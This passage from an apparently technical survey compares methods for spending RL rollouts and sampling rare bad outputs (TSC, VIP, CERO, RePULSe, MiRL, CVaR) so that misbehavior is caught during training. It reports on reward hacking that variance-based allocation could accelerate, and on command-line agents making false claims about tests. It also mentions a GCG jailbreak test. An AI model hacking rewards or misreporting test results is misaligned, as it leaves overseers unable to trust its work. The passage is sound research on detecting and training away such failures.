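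Their reasoning also shows that choosing informative answers differs from choosing good ones. If the two best answers have nearly the same embedding, comparing them reveals little, and comparing a good answer with a very different one is more useful. A labeler can compare two bad answers without harm if doing so improves the reward model. The same holds for harmful rollouts in training, as long as the grader recognizes them.

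These guarantees require a lot of data, however. The bound by Scheid and colleagues applies only when *T* is at least *d*². Mukherjee and colleagues started from 768-dimensional embeddings, which would require about 590,000 labels, while Scheid and colleagues put the usual size of such datasets at 1,000 to 100,000. Compressing the embeddings solves this problem, but it can discard the feature that distinguishes a harmful answer. Mukherjee and colleagues projected theirs to ten or six dimensions before combining questions with answers.

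Later work is closer to practice. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies D-optimal design to the last layer of a neural reward model, where the reward is linear in the network's learned features. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) lists versions that account for labelers' expertise. In *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026), Han, Goyal and Ma criticize the earlier designs for aiming at an accurate ranking or reward model instead of a good final policy. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their method generates many answers to each prompt and sends only the most informative pairs to labelers. They prove upper and lower bounds on how far the trained model falls short of the best one, and report that their designs needed fewer labels than common heuristics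 in tests that included film reviews and Anthropic's preference data.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a less favorable test. It compares random pairs with one uncertainty-based method in online DPO, where the pairs come from the model as it trains. The method picks the prompts on which the model's answers are most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. On four models with up to seven billion parameters, it didn't consistently increase how often a judge preferred the trained model's answers, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long as with random pairs. It did seem to prevent some failed runs. When Gemma-2B trained for harmlessness on random pairs, some runs collapsed, which lowered its accuracy on general benchmarks by 10 to 12 points on average with two of the judges, but with selected pairs its accuracy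 hardly changed. The optimal designs above are a different kind of method, so this result doesn't refute them, but it is a reason to require a comparison with random sampling.

Two differences make these methods hard to transfer to rare misbehavior. First, labels cost more than answers in preference collection, so it makes sense to generate many answers and label only a few. In RL with an automatic grader, generating the rollouts is often the main expense. Second, these methods can only select from answers the model has already produced. If a harmful answer occurs once in 10,000 samples, a set of 64 will almost always lack it, and then no choice of pairs can show it to a labeler.

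The linear assumption is also least plausible for rare failures, which matter most here. In the experiment on Anthropic's data, with 36 features, the theorem guarantees that some optimal design uses at most 666 of the 2,000 questions. The fitted weights must predict the values of answers to the other 1,334 or more. This is efficient if the features capture what people care about, but a failure tied to one question's wording, which no feature captures, would go unnoticed if that question were left out.

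## Moving rollouts between prompts during training

Once some rollouts have come back, a developer can see which prompts give varied rewards and which have already produced misbehavior, and can allocate later rollouts accordingly. Researchers published several of these *adaptive allocation* methods in 2026. All aim to improve accuracy on mathematics, code and similar tasks, and the researchers didn't count misbehavior in any of their experiments, but the methods still determine how often training samples a prompt that rarely fails.

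### Choosing prompts by their expected reward spread

Koyluoglu's Thompson-sampled curriculum (TSC) keeps the group size fixed and changes which prompts enter each step. Before generating any rollouts for a prompt, it predicts whether that prompt will give a mixed group.

1. Before training, sample eight rollouts per prompt from the untrained model. Sort the prompts into nine bins, for zero to eight correct answers.
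2. For each bin, keep an estimate *m* of the reward spread (the standard deviation of the rewards within a group) and a variance *v* that measures the uncertainty of *m*. Every bin starts with *m* = 0.3 and *v* = 0.01.
3. To fill each place in a training step, draw one random number per bin from a normal distribution with mean *m* and variance *v*. Take the bin with the highest number and pick a random prompt from it.
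4. Sample *G* rollouts for each chosen prompt, grade them and make the usual GRPO update.
5. For each group, update its bin with the observed spread *z*. Add 0.00001 to *v*, compute *g* = *v*/(*v* + 0.0356), then change *m* to *m* + *g*(*z* − *m*) and *v* to (1 − *g*)*v*.
6. For each bin that supplied no prompt, add 0.00001 to *v*, up to a limit of 0.01.

The random draw in step 3 is Thompson sampling, a technique from the 1930s that usually picks the most promising option but sometimes tries an uncertain one. If a bin's first group is all correct, the group's spread is zero and the bin's estimate falls from 0.30 to 0.23. After ten such groups, the estimate is about 0.08.

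Koyluoglu compared TSC with uniform sampling in ten combinations of prompts per step and group size, tuning the learning rate separately for each method. The table gives accuracy on held-out problems for the four combinations with 128 rollouts per step.

| Prompts × rollouts per prompt | Uniform sampling | TSC |
|---|---|---|
| 32 × 4 | 40.9% | 42.9% |
| 16 × 8 | 41.4% | 42.3% |
| 8 × 16 | 41.5% | 42.3% |
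| 4 × 32 | 41.6% | 42.5% |

Uniform sampling did best with few prompts and large groups, because it can only get more groups with mixed rewards by making the groups larger. TSC already picks prompts with varied rewards, and it did best with many prompts and small groups. Choosing prompts well can therefore partly replace sampling more rollouts per prompt. TSC's average gain over uniform sampling was only 0.64 points across all ten combinations of prompt count and group size, and it did worse in three of them, all with four prompts per step.

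These comparisons leave out the rollouts used in step 1. Sorting 37,970 prompts took 303,760 rollouts, 19 times as many as an entire training run with 64 rollouts per step, although later runs on the same prompts can reuse the result. The same rollouts could also be used to search for misbehavior. If the prompts resembled the concentrated pool, in which 1% of prompts elicit misbehavior in 10% of their rollouts, a grader checking for misbehavior would find about 300 instances, from about 216 of the 380 eliciting prompts.

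### Filtering uniform groups

A simpler approach is to discard prompts or groups of rollouts that give no training signal. Koyluoglu tested two such filters with eight prompts per step and eight rollouts per prompt. Uniform sampling reached 40.2% accuracy and TSC reached 42.3%. DAPO, which discards groups whose rollouts all succeed or all fail, reached 42.5% but generated 2.1 times as many rollouts as the other methods. The second filter dropped every prompt that the model had solved in all or none of eight attempts before training. It reached 41.2% without extra rollouts during training.

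DAPO filters prompts during training but keeps returning to them, whereas a filter applied before training removes them permanently. Such a filter would drop almost every prompt on which the model fails only once in 1,000 rollouts, as would the selection method that Liu and colleagues at Meta used for content moderation.

Across the ten combinations, the share of unmixed groups that TSC eliminated did not correlate with its gain in accuracy. A developer who wants to keep nearly solved prompts for safety reasons may therefore lose less accuracy than the usual argument for filtering suggests.

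### Changing the number of rollouts per prompt

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, choose a group size for each prompt in the batch. Their method, VIP, minimizes the total variance of the gradient estimate. With RLOO, they find that a prompt with success probability *q* and *n* rollouts contributes a variance proportional to *q*(1 − *q*)/(*n* − 1). Minimizing the sum over the batch gives

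$$n = 1 + c\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

where the constant *c* makes the batch use exactly its budget. A minimum of at least three rollouts and a maximum limit the result. VIP predicts *q* with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that here carries results from one prompt over to prompts with similar text.

*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Panaganti, Liang and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rollout-GDRO, which sorts prompts into bins by how often at least one of eight rollouts succeeds. It then sets a group size, the number of rollouts per prompt, for each bin, with an average of four. The paper's theory leads to the same square-root rule as Neyman's for surveys, but in practice the method learns the group sizes by trial and error.

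Both methods work within a fixed budget for each step. *Cross-Epoch Adaptive Rollout Optimization for RL Post-Training* (Zong, Wang and Jiang, 2026) instead spreads one budget over the entire run. It estimates *q*(1 − *q*) from each prompt's past results, assigns less value to further rollouts as a prompt accumulates them, and sets a threshold that rises when rollouts are used faster than planned. In each epoch, prompts valued above the threshold get the maximum number of rollouts, and the others get none. A later version, *CERO* (Zong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), gives a prompt a group of eight rollouts each time it is selected, and adjusts which prompts to select, how often and when. It also gives older results less weight, since the model keeps changing.

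*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (Moradi Kalarde, Toroghi and colleagues, 2026) assigns rollouts one at a time within a batch, after seeing each reward. Its method, AdaRoll-GRPO, maximizes the smallest reward variance of any prompt in the batch. It computes in advance the best next choice for every possible record of successes and failures and stores these choices in a table. The table grows very quickly with batch size, and the paper's example covers only four prompts and 16 rollouts.

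The gains below are percentage points over the same algorithm with equal group sizes or uniform sampling, at the same number of training rollouts.

| Method | What it adjusts | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Panaganti and colleagues, January | Group size for each difficulty bin | 5.4 to 6.0 in pass@8 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, February | Group size for each prompt in the batch | 2.1 on average on two competitions |
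| Zong and colleagues, June | Maximum or no rollouts for each prompt | 1.5 to 6.0 |
| Zong and colleagues, October | Which prompts get a group, and when | 1.6 to 2.6 |
| Moradi Kalarde and colleagues, October | Which prompt gets the next rollout | 0.2 to 11.2 |
| Koyluoglu, November | Which prompts enter each step | −1.4 to 2.1 |

The rows differ in models, tests and tuning, so they can't be used to rank the methods. VIP's average comes from 24 comparisons on competitions with 30 problems each, and accuracy rose in 19 of the comparisons. The October version of CERO has the best control. The control kept the same group sizes and rollout schedule but assigned the groups to random prompts, which lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 3.6 points. The choice of prompts therefore matters, at least for common failures.

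### What these rules do to a rare failure

If the model misbehaves in one of every 1,000 rollouts on a prompt and succeeds in the rest, the square root of *q*(1 − *q*) is 0.032, compared with 0.5 for a prompt it solves half the time. A pure square-root rule would give the first prompt about one sixteenth as many rollouts as the second. If the second prompt gets 16 rollouts, VIP's formula assigns 1.9 to the first, and its minimum raises this to three. A group of three contains the misbehavior 0.3% of the time, compared with 0.8% for a group of eight.

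Giving fewer rollouts to prompts that almost always produce a zero gradient is sensible for keeping the total noise in the update low, since those prompts add little noise. Measuring rare failures, however, requires precision relative to the failure rate. Estimating a rate of one in 1,000 to within a given percentage of its value takes about 1,000 times as many rollouts as estimating a rate of one half equally well, so a developer who wanted that precision would shift rollouts toward the prompts that rarely fail.

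TSC would very probably put the prompt in the bin for eight correct answers out of eight. Once ten groups from that bin have been all correct, the bin's estimate is so low, and its uncertainty grows so slowly, that TSC has almost no chance of drawing from it again in a 250-step run. Rollout-GDRO's difficulty bins are too coarse to help. A prompt that the model fails half the time still gets at least one success in eight rollouts 99.6% of the time, so it almost always lands in the same bin as a prompt that the model fails once in 1,000 rollouts.

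In practice, CERO favors prompts of middling difficulty less strongly. Zong and colleagues report that it selected prompts with a predicted success rate between 40% and 60% at 1.72 times the average rate. It selected prompts at either extreme at about 0.65 times the average, so a nearly solved prompt would lose roughly a third of its rollouts.

This criticism does not apply to AdaRoll-GRPO, which often gives extra rollouts to prompts on which every answer so far was correct. It does so because its objective depends on the prompt with the least varied rewards. In the batches that Moradi Kalarde and colleagues plot, many such prompts received well over the average of eight rollouts. But the extra rollouts stop soon after a failure appears, because each further success then lowers the reward variance again. Two of the objectives that the researchers tested but did not adopt would do worse, since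 they stop sampling a prompt after its first success.

The criticism applies to misbehavior on prompts the model otherwise solves. On a prompt of medium difficulty, a rule that favors prompts with varied rewards allocates extra rollouts anyway, and some will contain the misbehavior. Rewarded misbehavior is more worrying. If honest attempts at a task always fail and a hack earns full reward, only the hack makes rewards vary. As the hack spreads toward half the rollouts, a variance rule with up-to-date estimates would send more rollouts to that task and speed up the hacking.

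Sampling nearly solved prompts less often does not necessarily make the model less reliable on them. Koyluoglu counted the held-out problems that the model solved in all 16 attempts after training but not before. TSC produced 21.3 of these per run and uniform sampling 16.4, although TSC drew mostly on prompts that the untrained model solved three to five times out of eight. Before training, the model had solved most of these held-out problems in 12 to 15 of 16 attempts. Improvement on medium prompts evidently carried over to easier ones, but those easier problems started with failure rates of 6% to 25%, far above one in 1,000.

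Much of the conflict comes from allocating rollouts based on reward. If the grader flags misbehavior separately, a developer can apply the same square-root rule to the flag instead. Prompts where the model misbehaves in 10% of rollouts then get the most rollouts, regardless of how hard the task is. But the developer can't identify these prompts until the grader has flagged at least one rollout from each.

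### Screening widely and following up

A developer can get that sighting by sampling many prompts once each, then returning to those on which the model misbehaved. Suppose the developer samples one rollout on each of 4,000 prompts from the concentrated pool. About four of those rollouts will be bad. Another 64 rollouts on each of the four prompts that produced them would yield about 26 more instances, whereas the same 256 rollouts on fresh prompts would yield 0.26. The table compares this plan with two fixed splits of the same budget.

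| Plan, 4,256 rollouts in total | Expected instances | Eliciting prompts found |
|---|---|---|
| One rollout on each of 4,256 prompts | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Eight rollouts on each of 532 prompts | 4.3 | 3.0 |
| One on each of 4,000 prompts, then 64 more on each hit | 29.6 | 4.0 |

The follow-up reduces the number of discoveries by 0.25 on average but yields seven times as many instances of misbehavior. In the even pool, where every prompt misbehaves once in 1,000 rollouts, the plan would find 4.3 instances, the same as the other plans. The follow-up also shows which kind of pool the developer has, because a prompt that misbehaves 10% of the time will almost certainly do so again within 64 rollouts, while a prompt from the even pool has a 6% chance of doing so.

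For RLOO and GRPO, the follow-up also supplies the only training signal. The group should exclude the rollout that triggered the follow-up, because that rollout was selected for being bad and including it would overstate how often the model misbehaves on the prompt.

The method in *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* already does something similar for accuracy. As Koyluoglu describes it, the method uses some rollouts to estimate each prompt's success rate and runs the rest on prompts whose rate falls in a middle band. A safety version would run more rollouts on prompts where misbehavior was flagged.

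### What search theory guarantees

The screening plan resembles the problem studied in *Finding a most biased coin with fewest flips* (2012). Given an unlimited supply of coins, a small share α of which are more likely to land heads, the goal is to identify one of these with as few flips as possible. Here a coin is a prompt, and heads is misbehavior. The player can flip any coin again or take a new one, and so must divide flips between trying more coins and testing each coin more.

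Jamieson, Haas and Recht (2016), in *On the Detection of Mixture Distributions*, give a lower bound on the expected number of flips for any strategy, however adaptive. Up to a constant factor, it is the larger of 1/α and

$$\frac{1}{\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\theta_0,\theta_1)}$$

where θ₀ and θ₁ are the chances of heads for ordinary and biased coins, and KL is a standard measure of how easily flips of an ordinary coin rule out the biased kind. For the concentrated pool, α is 0.01 and the KL term is −ln 0.9 = 0.105, so the bound is about 950. One rollout on each new prompt finds its first eliciting prompt after 1,000 rollouts on average, which leaves little room for a cleverer search unless something about the prompts hints at their risk.

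Follow-up matters more when ordinary prompts also misbehave occasionally. If the other 99% did so once in 1,000 rollouts, a screen of 4,000 prompts would give about eight hits, only half of them on risky prompts, and running more rollouts on each prompt that produced a hit would separate the two kinds. Jamieson and colleagues prove that when the two kinds of coin behave very similarly, flipping every coin equally often takes more flips than an adaptive strategy, by a factor of order ln(1/α) even with the best fixed number of flips per coin. For α = 0.01, ln(1/α) is 4.6. Their adaptive strategies come close to the lower bound and don't require α or either probability as inputs, which is essential here because a developer wouldn't know them.

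Finding one bad prompt is a modest goal. A developer may want every prompt whose misbehavior rate exceeds some threshold τ. In the terms of bandit theory, which studies how to choose repeatedly among uncertain options or "arms", this is a thresholding problem. Locatelli, Gutzeit and Carpentier (2016), in *An optimal algorithm for the Thresholding Bandit Problem*, compare it to an exam with a pass mark, while picking the best arms is a contest. Their algorithm samples each arm once, then repeatedly samples the arm with the smallest value of

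$$\sqrt{T_i}\,\left(\lvert\hat\mu_i-\tau\rvert+\varepsilon\right)$$

where *T* is the number of samples from the arm so far, μ̂ is their average and ε is the allowed error. These are the arms whose side of the threshold is least certain. The probability of misclassifying any arm falls exponentially with the budget, and no algorithm can improve on that rate by more than a constant factor in the exponent across problems of equal difficulty.

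Applied to the 4,000 prompts with a threshold of 5% and ε = 0, the algorithm would keep sampling the clean prompts instead of following up on the hits. A prompt with one bad rollout has an average of 1, so its value is 0.95. A prompt with one clean rollout has a value of 0.05 and would need about 360 clean rollouts to reach 0.95. Sampling the clean prompts suits the algorithm's purpose, since the undiscovered risky prompts are among them, but it collects few repeat instances of the misbehavior for training.

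The guarantee is also far too weak to help at this scale. For these 4,000 prompts, it limits the chance of error to 5% only with more than 600 million rollouts, whereas sampling every prompt 64 times (256,000 rollouts) has a 95% chance of catching all 40 risky prompts in the concentrated pool. *Thresholding Bandit with Optimal Aggregate Regret* (Tao, Blanco and colleagues, 2019) minimizes the expected number of misclassified arms instead of the chance of any mistake. This is a more realistic aim when a run can't be expected to find every risky prompt.

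Ecologists and survey statisticians face the same difficulty with rare animals or diseases that occur in patches. In *Adaptive Cluster Sampling* (1990), Steven Thompson proposed drawing a random sample of sites, adding the neighbors of any site that met a set condition, and repeating this for each added site. He derived estimates of the overall average that remain unbiased despite the uneven sampling. For language models, the neighbors could be rewordings of a prompt or other prompts on the same subject. Angell and colleagues' rewriting experiments suggest that these could have very different elicitation probabilities. A developer could also train VIP's Gaussian process on misbehavior flags, so that finding misbehavior on one prompt would raise the predicted rate for similar prompts.

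Thompson's unbiased estimates assume that visiting a site reveals its true value, but a risky prompt usually produces no misbehavior in a single rollout. In the example, dividing all 29.6 instances by all 4,256 rollouts, including the follow-up, puts the pool's misbehavior rate at 0.7%, seven times the true rate. Giving each of the four follow-up prompts its measured rate of 10% and every other prompt zero puts it at 0.01%, a tenth of the true rate. The first 4,000 rollouts alone give the right rate on average, so the developer should keep their results separate from those of the follow-up.

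### Missed prompts, false alarms and a changing model

The screen finds four of about 40 risky prompts. Ten passes over all 4,000 prompts would find about 26 of the risky ones, but would take 40,000 rollouts plus the follow-ups. The follow-ups help with the missed prompts only if the penalty generalizes or the hits can be used to find similar prompts.

False alarms can be a bigger problem than misses. If the grader wrongly flags 2% of good rollouts, the screen produces about 80 false hits along with the four real ones. Following up on all 84 takes nearly 5,400 rollouts, more than the screen itself. A second, more careful grader could check the flagged rollouts first. Repeated sampling would also expose the errors if they are independent, but a grader that misreads a particular prompt will misread it in the follow-up too.

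The theory above assumes that each prompt's misbehavior rate stays fixed, but training changes it. Following up on a hit before the next update avoids part of this problem, because the same model produces both the hit and the further rollouts. Rollouts without misbehavior still become outdated as training continues. In the October version of CERO, Zong and colleagues multiply the evidence from earlier rounds by a factor ρ in each new round. With ρ = 0.9 and eight rollouts every round, a prompt's record never counts for more than about 80 rollouts. By the rule of three, even a record with no misbehavior could rule out only rates above about 4%. Discounting old evidence this quickly helps with common failures, whose rates a few new rollouts can measure again, but rare failures require longer records.

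CERO's guarantees in the June version cover only prompts whose value stays fixed. The October version allows that value to change, but its bound worsens as success rates change more between rounds. Both versions measure performance by an assumed formula for the value of rollouts rather than by the trained model's accuracy or safety.

### How much weight extra rollouts carry

Whether extra rollouts give a prompt more weight in training depends on how the loss is combined. Nguyen et al. and Panaganti et al. average the loss over each prompt's rollouts, so a prompt with 64 rollouts has the same nominal weight as a prompt with eight. Other implementations could sum the loss over all rollouts in the batch, which would give the prompt with 64 rollouts eight times the weight. If the model misbehaves in 10% of a prompt's rollouts and succeeds in the rest, going from eight rollouts to 64 changes the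 average push against the misbehavior as follows.

| Method | Loss averaged within each prompt | Loss summed over rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| RLOO | no change | 8 times as large |
| GRPO | 1.4 times as large | about 11 times as large |

If the code averages within prompts, 26 extra instances still make the push more regular, but they don't have the effect of 26 extra penalties.

VIP sets each group size before sampling, which keeps RLOO's gradient estimate unbiased. AdaRoll-GRPO decides whether to continue sampling after seeing the rewards, so a group's composition partly depends on when sampling stopped, which can bias the estimate. Using a follow-up group of fixed size, separate from the screening rollouts, avoids this bias.

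Developers can also set the weight directly. Panaganti and colleagues tested a second method, Prompt-GDRO, that keeps group sizes equal and multiplies the advantages in bins with high loss. Using such a multiplier on prompts with confirmed misbehavior would strengthen the penalty without more rollouts. But it would also concentrate training on the four prompts the screen found, and the model might learn to behave well only on those. Spreading the 64 follow-up rollouts over several rewordings of each prompt would reduce that risk, if the rewordings also elicit the misbehavior.

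## Sampling bad outputs on purpose

Moving rollouts between prompts doesn't change how the model answers each one, so a harmful answer with a one-in-a-million chance on a prompt stays just as rare. The alternative is to draw answers from a proposal model that misbehaves more often, or to start the model at a point where it is likely to misbehave.

### Importance sampling

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 1,000 rollouts, and a proposal model gives one half the time. The proposal's 50% is useless as an estimate of the original rate. *Importance sampling* corrects it by multiplying each result by a weight, the answer's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal:

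$$w(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_{\text{prop}}(y)}$$

| Outcome | Probability under the model | Probability under the proposal | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.002 |
| Harmless | 0.999 | 0.5 | 1.998 |

If a harmful answer counts as 1 and a harmless one as 0, the weighted average is 0.5 × 0.002 = 0.001, the original rate. Estimating that rate with a relative standard error of 10% takes about 100 samples from the proposal, compared with about 100,000 from the model.

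This works so well because there is only one kind of harmful answer. Suppose there are two, each with probability 0.0005 under the model, and the proposal produces the first almost half the time but the second only once in 10,000 samples. The second kind has a weight of 5. In 99% of runs with 100 samples, it never appears, and the estimate is about half the true rate. In most of the remaining runs, it appears once, and the estimate is about 50 times too high.

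Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into these two parts. If a share *s* of the proposal's samples show the behavior, the variance of the estimate relative to the square of the true rate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1-s}{s} + \frac{D}{s}\right]$$

where *n* is the number of samples and *D* (a chi-square divergence) measures how badly the proposal's mix of bad answers matches the model's own mix. The first term is 1 in both examples. The second is zero in the first example and about 2,500 in the other, which makes that proposal worse than sampling from the model directly, even though half its answers are harmful. A small sample won't reveal the problem, because the missing answers are the ones with the large weights.

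Long answers make this harder because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If the proposal makes each token of a 100-token answer just 5% less likely than the model does, the answer's weight is 169. Angell and colleagues limit the weights by blending the unsafe model's next-token probabilities with the original's, and by switching back to the original after the first few tokens. *Iterative Unalignment* instead fine-tunes a copy of the model to produce the event, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. It was tested on models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, using specified events, such as the appearance of certain tokens, with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. On average it was more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the training of the copy. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language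 Models* (2026) samples only from the original model, but shifts the budget toward promising partial answers as they are being written.

### RePULSe: training on a proposal's bad answers

These methods measure a rare behavior. Zhao and colleagues, whose argument about unsampled outputs supplied the second premise, use a proposal to train the behavior away. Their method is called RePULSe, and they presented it at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It starts from a target distribution that favors low-reward answers:

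$$\sigma(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\, e^{-\beta r(x,y)}$$

A larger β concentrates the target on the worst answers. The factor π keeps it on bad answers the model might actually give, so the target changes as the model learns. Nobody can sample from the target exactly, so a second language model learns to approximate it.

1. Sample several answers to each prompt from the proposal and score them with the reward model.
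2. Weight each answer by its probability under the target relative to its probability under the proposal, and rescale the weights for each prompt so that they sum to one.
3. Update the proposal to match the target more closely, using a loss that penalizes it for leaving out kinds of answers that the target includes.
4. Sample ordinary rollouts from the model and compute their RLOO advantages *A*.
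5. Update the model with both sets of samples.

The combined update is

$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\sigma}\left[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

The first part is ordinary RL, and the second lowers the probability of answers drawn from the target. The setting λ controls the balance.

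The second part changes what the model is trained to do. RePULSe weights its samples toward the low-reward target, where bad answers stay common long after they have become rare in the model. Plain importance sampling would give the proposal's harmful answers their weights of 0.002, so the average push against them would be the same as in ordinary RL, though less noisy, and it would still fade as the behavior became rarer.

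The table shows the size of the difference in the simplest model from earlier, where one adjustable number sets the failure rate. It assumes a reward of 1 for a good answer and 0 for a bad one, β = 10, λ = 0.1 and perfect sampling from the target.

| Failure rate | Share of bad answers in the target | Average push from ordinary RL | Average push from the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 0.001 | 0.096 |
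| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 0.000001 | 0.0022 |

As the failure becomes 1,000 times rarer, the ordinary push shrinks by a factor of 1,000 and the extra push by a factor of about 44.

Zhao and colleagues show that, on average, the extra term acts like subtracting λe^(−βr)/*Z* from the reward, where *Z* is the model's current average of e^(−βr) on that prompt. *Z* shrinks as bad answers become rarer, so the penalty on each one grows. In the example, a bad answer loses about 96 points at a failure rate of one in 1,000 and about 2,200 at one in a million. The model is therefore no longer maximizing average reward and may lose some of it. When training also penalizes drift from the original model, as it usually does, a model that has reached the best possible average can reduce bad outputs further only by giving up some of that average.

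### What the RePULSe experiments found

The first experiment trained DistilGPT2, a very small model, to complete the phrase "This man is a" with two tokens. A toxicity classifier supplied the reward, and an output counted as bad if it contained any token from a short list, mostly swear words. Because outputs were only two tokens long, Zhao and colleagues could calculate the total probability of a bad output instead of estimating it. RLOO and PPO reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all. RePULSe kept reducing it and ended far lower, with almost the same average reward. By the end, the trained model typically wrote harmless phrases like "member member", while the proposal kept the first word and made the second vulgar.

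Two larger experiments used 20,000 training prompts, some adversarial and some ordinary.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Model | SmolLM-135M-Instruct | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
| Longest answer | 20 tokens | 100 tokens |
| Rollouts per prompt | 5 | 4 |
| Reward that counts as bad | below −5 | below −7 |
| Test answers per trained model | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 5 |

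Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with PPO, RLOO, RLOO with an extra penalty for low rewards, and a version of RePULSe that used the model itself as the proposal. Every method had the same number of samples, but RePULSe drew half of its samples from the proposal, so it made two passes over the prompts while the others made four. Each method has settings that trade average reward against bad outputs, so they compared the best combinations of the two that each method could reach. RePULSe had a better trade-off than the other methods with the larger model. With the smaller model, its advantage appeared only among the combinations with the fewest bad outputs.

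This is some of the best evidence against relying on more rollouts, because the bad outputs really were rare. Zhao and colleagues also compared the worst 0.01% of answers from the smaller model and the worst 0.3% from the larger one, fractions they chose to match their thresholds for a bad output. Here, training a proposal worked better than doubling the number of ordinary rollouts. However, the alternatives used the extra rollouts for more passes over the prompts, so nobody has compared RePULSe with larger groups. The reward model that defined a bad output was also used in training, so the results don't show whether people would find fewer answers harmful.

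A robustness test used Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an attack that searches for a string of tokens that makes the model comply with a harmful request when added to the prompt. The attack counted as successful on a prompt if any of 1,000 answers was bad. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate, but the test used only ten prompts, too few for a precise comparison.

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their models were small and close to convergence, so the alternatives gained little from their additional updates. When they weakened the penalty for drifting from the original model, training took longer to converge, and RePULSe with two passes did much worse than the alternatives with four. They also note that the proposal model is trained to be harmful, so a capable version would be dangerous if it leaked.

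If the original model almost never misbehaves, the most serious limit may be that the proposal has few bad answers to learn from at the start. A graded reward helps, because mildly bad answers can lead the proposal toward worse ones. A yes-or-no flag gives no direction until a bad answer is sampled, and Zhao and colleagues got worse results when their target used a simple cutoff. Yang and colleagues avoid the problem with a separate guiding signal, such as the probability of a command that the failure requires, but someone has to know what that command is.

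### MiRL: starting just before the mistake

Tian and colleagues change the starting point of the rollout instead of the model that produces it. Their method, MiRL, trains command-line agents, which may take dozens of steps on a task and go wrong at only one or two of them. It builds on the catalogue of mistakes described earlier, which another language model sorted into kinds. MiRL targets eight kinds that each made up at least 1% of the mistakes, from false claims about tests (15.4%) to printing a binary file as text (1.4%).

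For each kind of mistake, Tian and colleagues took 80 *prefixes*, records of everything up to the step before the mistake, or 640 in total. To resume from a prefix, they had to rebuild the computer's state by rerunning the prefix's commands. They kept only the 219 prefixes, from 189 tasks, for which every command gave the same output as before.

The agent then continues from the prefix in groups of 16 rollouts. A rollout earns a reward only if it passes the task's tests *and* a judge model finds no sign of the targeted mistake in the next five steps. If passing the tests were enough, an agent that claimed success without checking would still earn the reward whenever its work happened to be correct.

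Starting rollouts from a prefix makes the mistake common. On new prefixes where the agent had made false claims about tests, the untrained model made such claims again in 26.7% of rollouts. At that rate, 99% of groups of 16 rollouts would contain at least one instance. Every continuation still comes from the current model, so the method needs no importance weights.

TMax, the ordinary recipe, starts each task from the beginning and rewards only passing the tests. The table gives the rate of false claims about tests on 20 new prefixes, with 16 rollouts per prefix. MiRL used the first judge in training but not the second.

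| Judge | Before training | TMax | MiRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26.7% | 22.5% | 8.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 29.8% | 28.4% | 11.7% |

Tian and colleagues measured four kinds of mistake, and MiRL lowered their average rate by 43% to 57%, depending on the judge. TMax nearly eliminated one kind, steps with no runnable command, but made printing binary files about five times as common. This is another case where training that ignored a misbehavior made it worse.

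MiRL also improved the agent's scores on two sets of command-line tasks. The models in the first four rows below were trained with the same number of tasks and training steps. The last row shows the released TMax model, whose training drew on 14,600 tasks and used nearly three times as many rollouts as MiRL.

| Training | Terminal-Bench Lite | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| TMax on 189 random tasks | 43.4% | 17.6% |
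| TMax on the 189 tasks with known mistakes | 37.4% | 16.5% |
| Same tasks, starting from the prefixes | 45.3% | 18.0% |
| Same, with the judge's condition (MiRL) | 51.8% | 21.3% |
| Released TMax model | 47.4% | 20.6% |

The second row shows a risk of adaptive allocation. Moving rollouts to the tasks where the agent misbehaved lowered its scores, because those tasks were harder and 42.9% of groups failed completely, compared with 27.3% on random tasks. The gains came from starting at the right step and from penalizing the mistake. Tian and colleagues don't report how the training in the second row affected misbehavior.

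They trained one model once with each recipe, so the differences could partly reflect luck. They also measured mistakes only from prefixes where the agent had already gone wrong, and didn't report how often the trained agent makes them when it starts a task from scratch.

*Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) applies a similar idea to harmful requests. It begins some rollouts with unsafe reasoning written by a less safe model and trains the model to recover and answer safely. For harmless requests, it begins with overcautious reasoning instead. The ability to recover carried over to ordinary use, where nobody supplies the flawed beginning.

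### Optimizing the worst outcomes

Another way to focus on rare failures is to change the objective but keep the ordinary rollouts. *Conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure that is also used in finance, is the average reward among the worst fraction α of outcomes:

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \mathbb{E}\left[R \mid R \le q_\alpha\right]$$

where *q*_α is the reward that marks off that fraction. Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, train GPT-2 and GPT-J this way to continue film reviews positively and online comments without toxicity. Their update uses only the worst rollouts in each batch and pushes each one down according to how far its reward falls below the cutoff. Training starts with the full batch, so that the model first learns what good answers look like, and then gradually narrows to the worst part. The resulting models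 did better than ordinary RLHF, especially on the most negative or toxic prompts.

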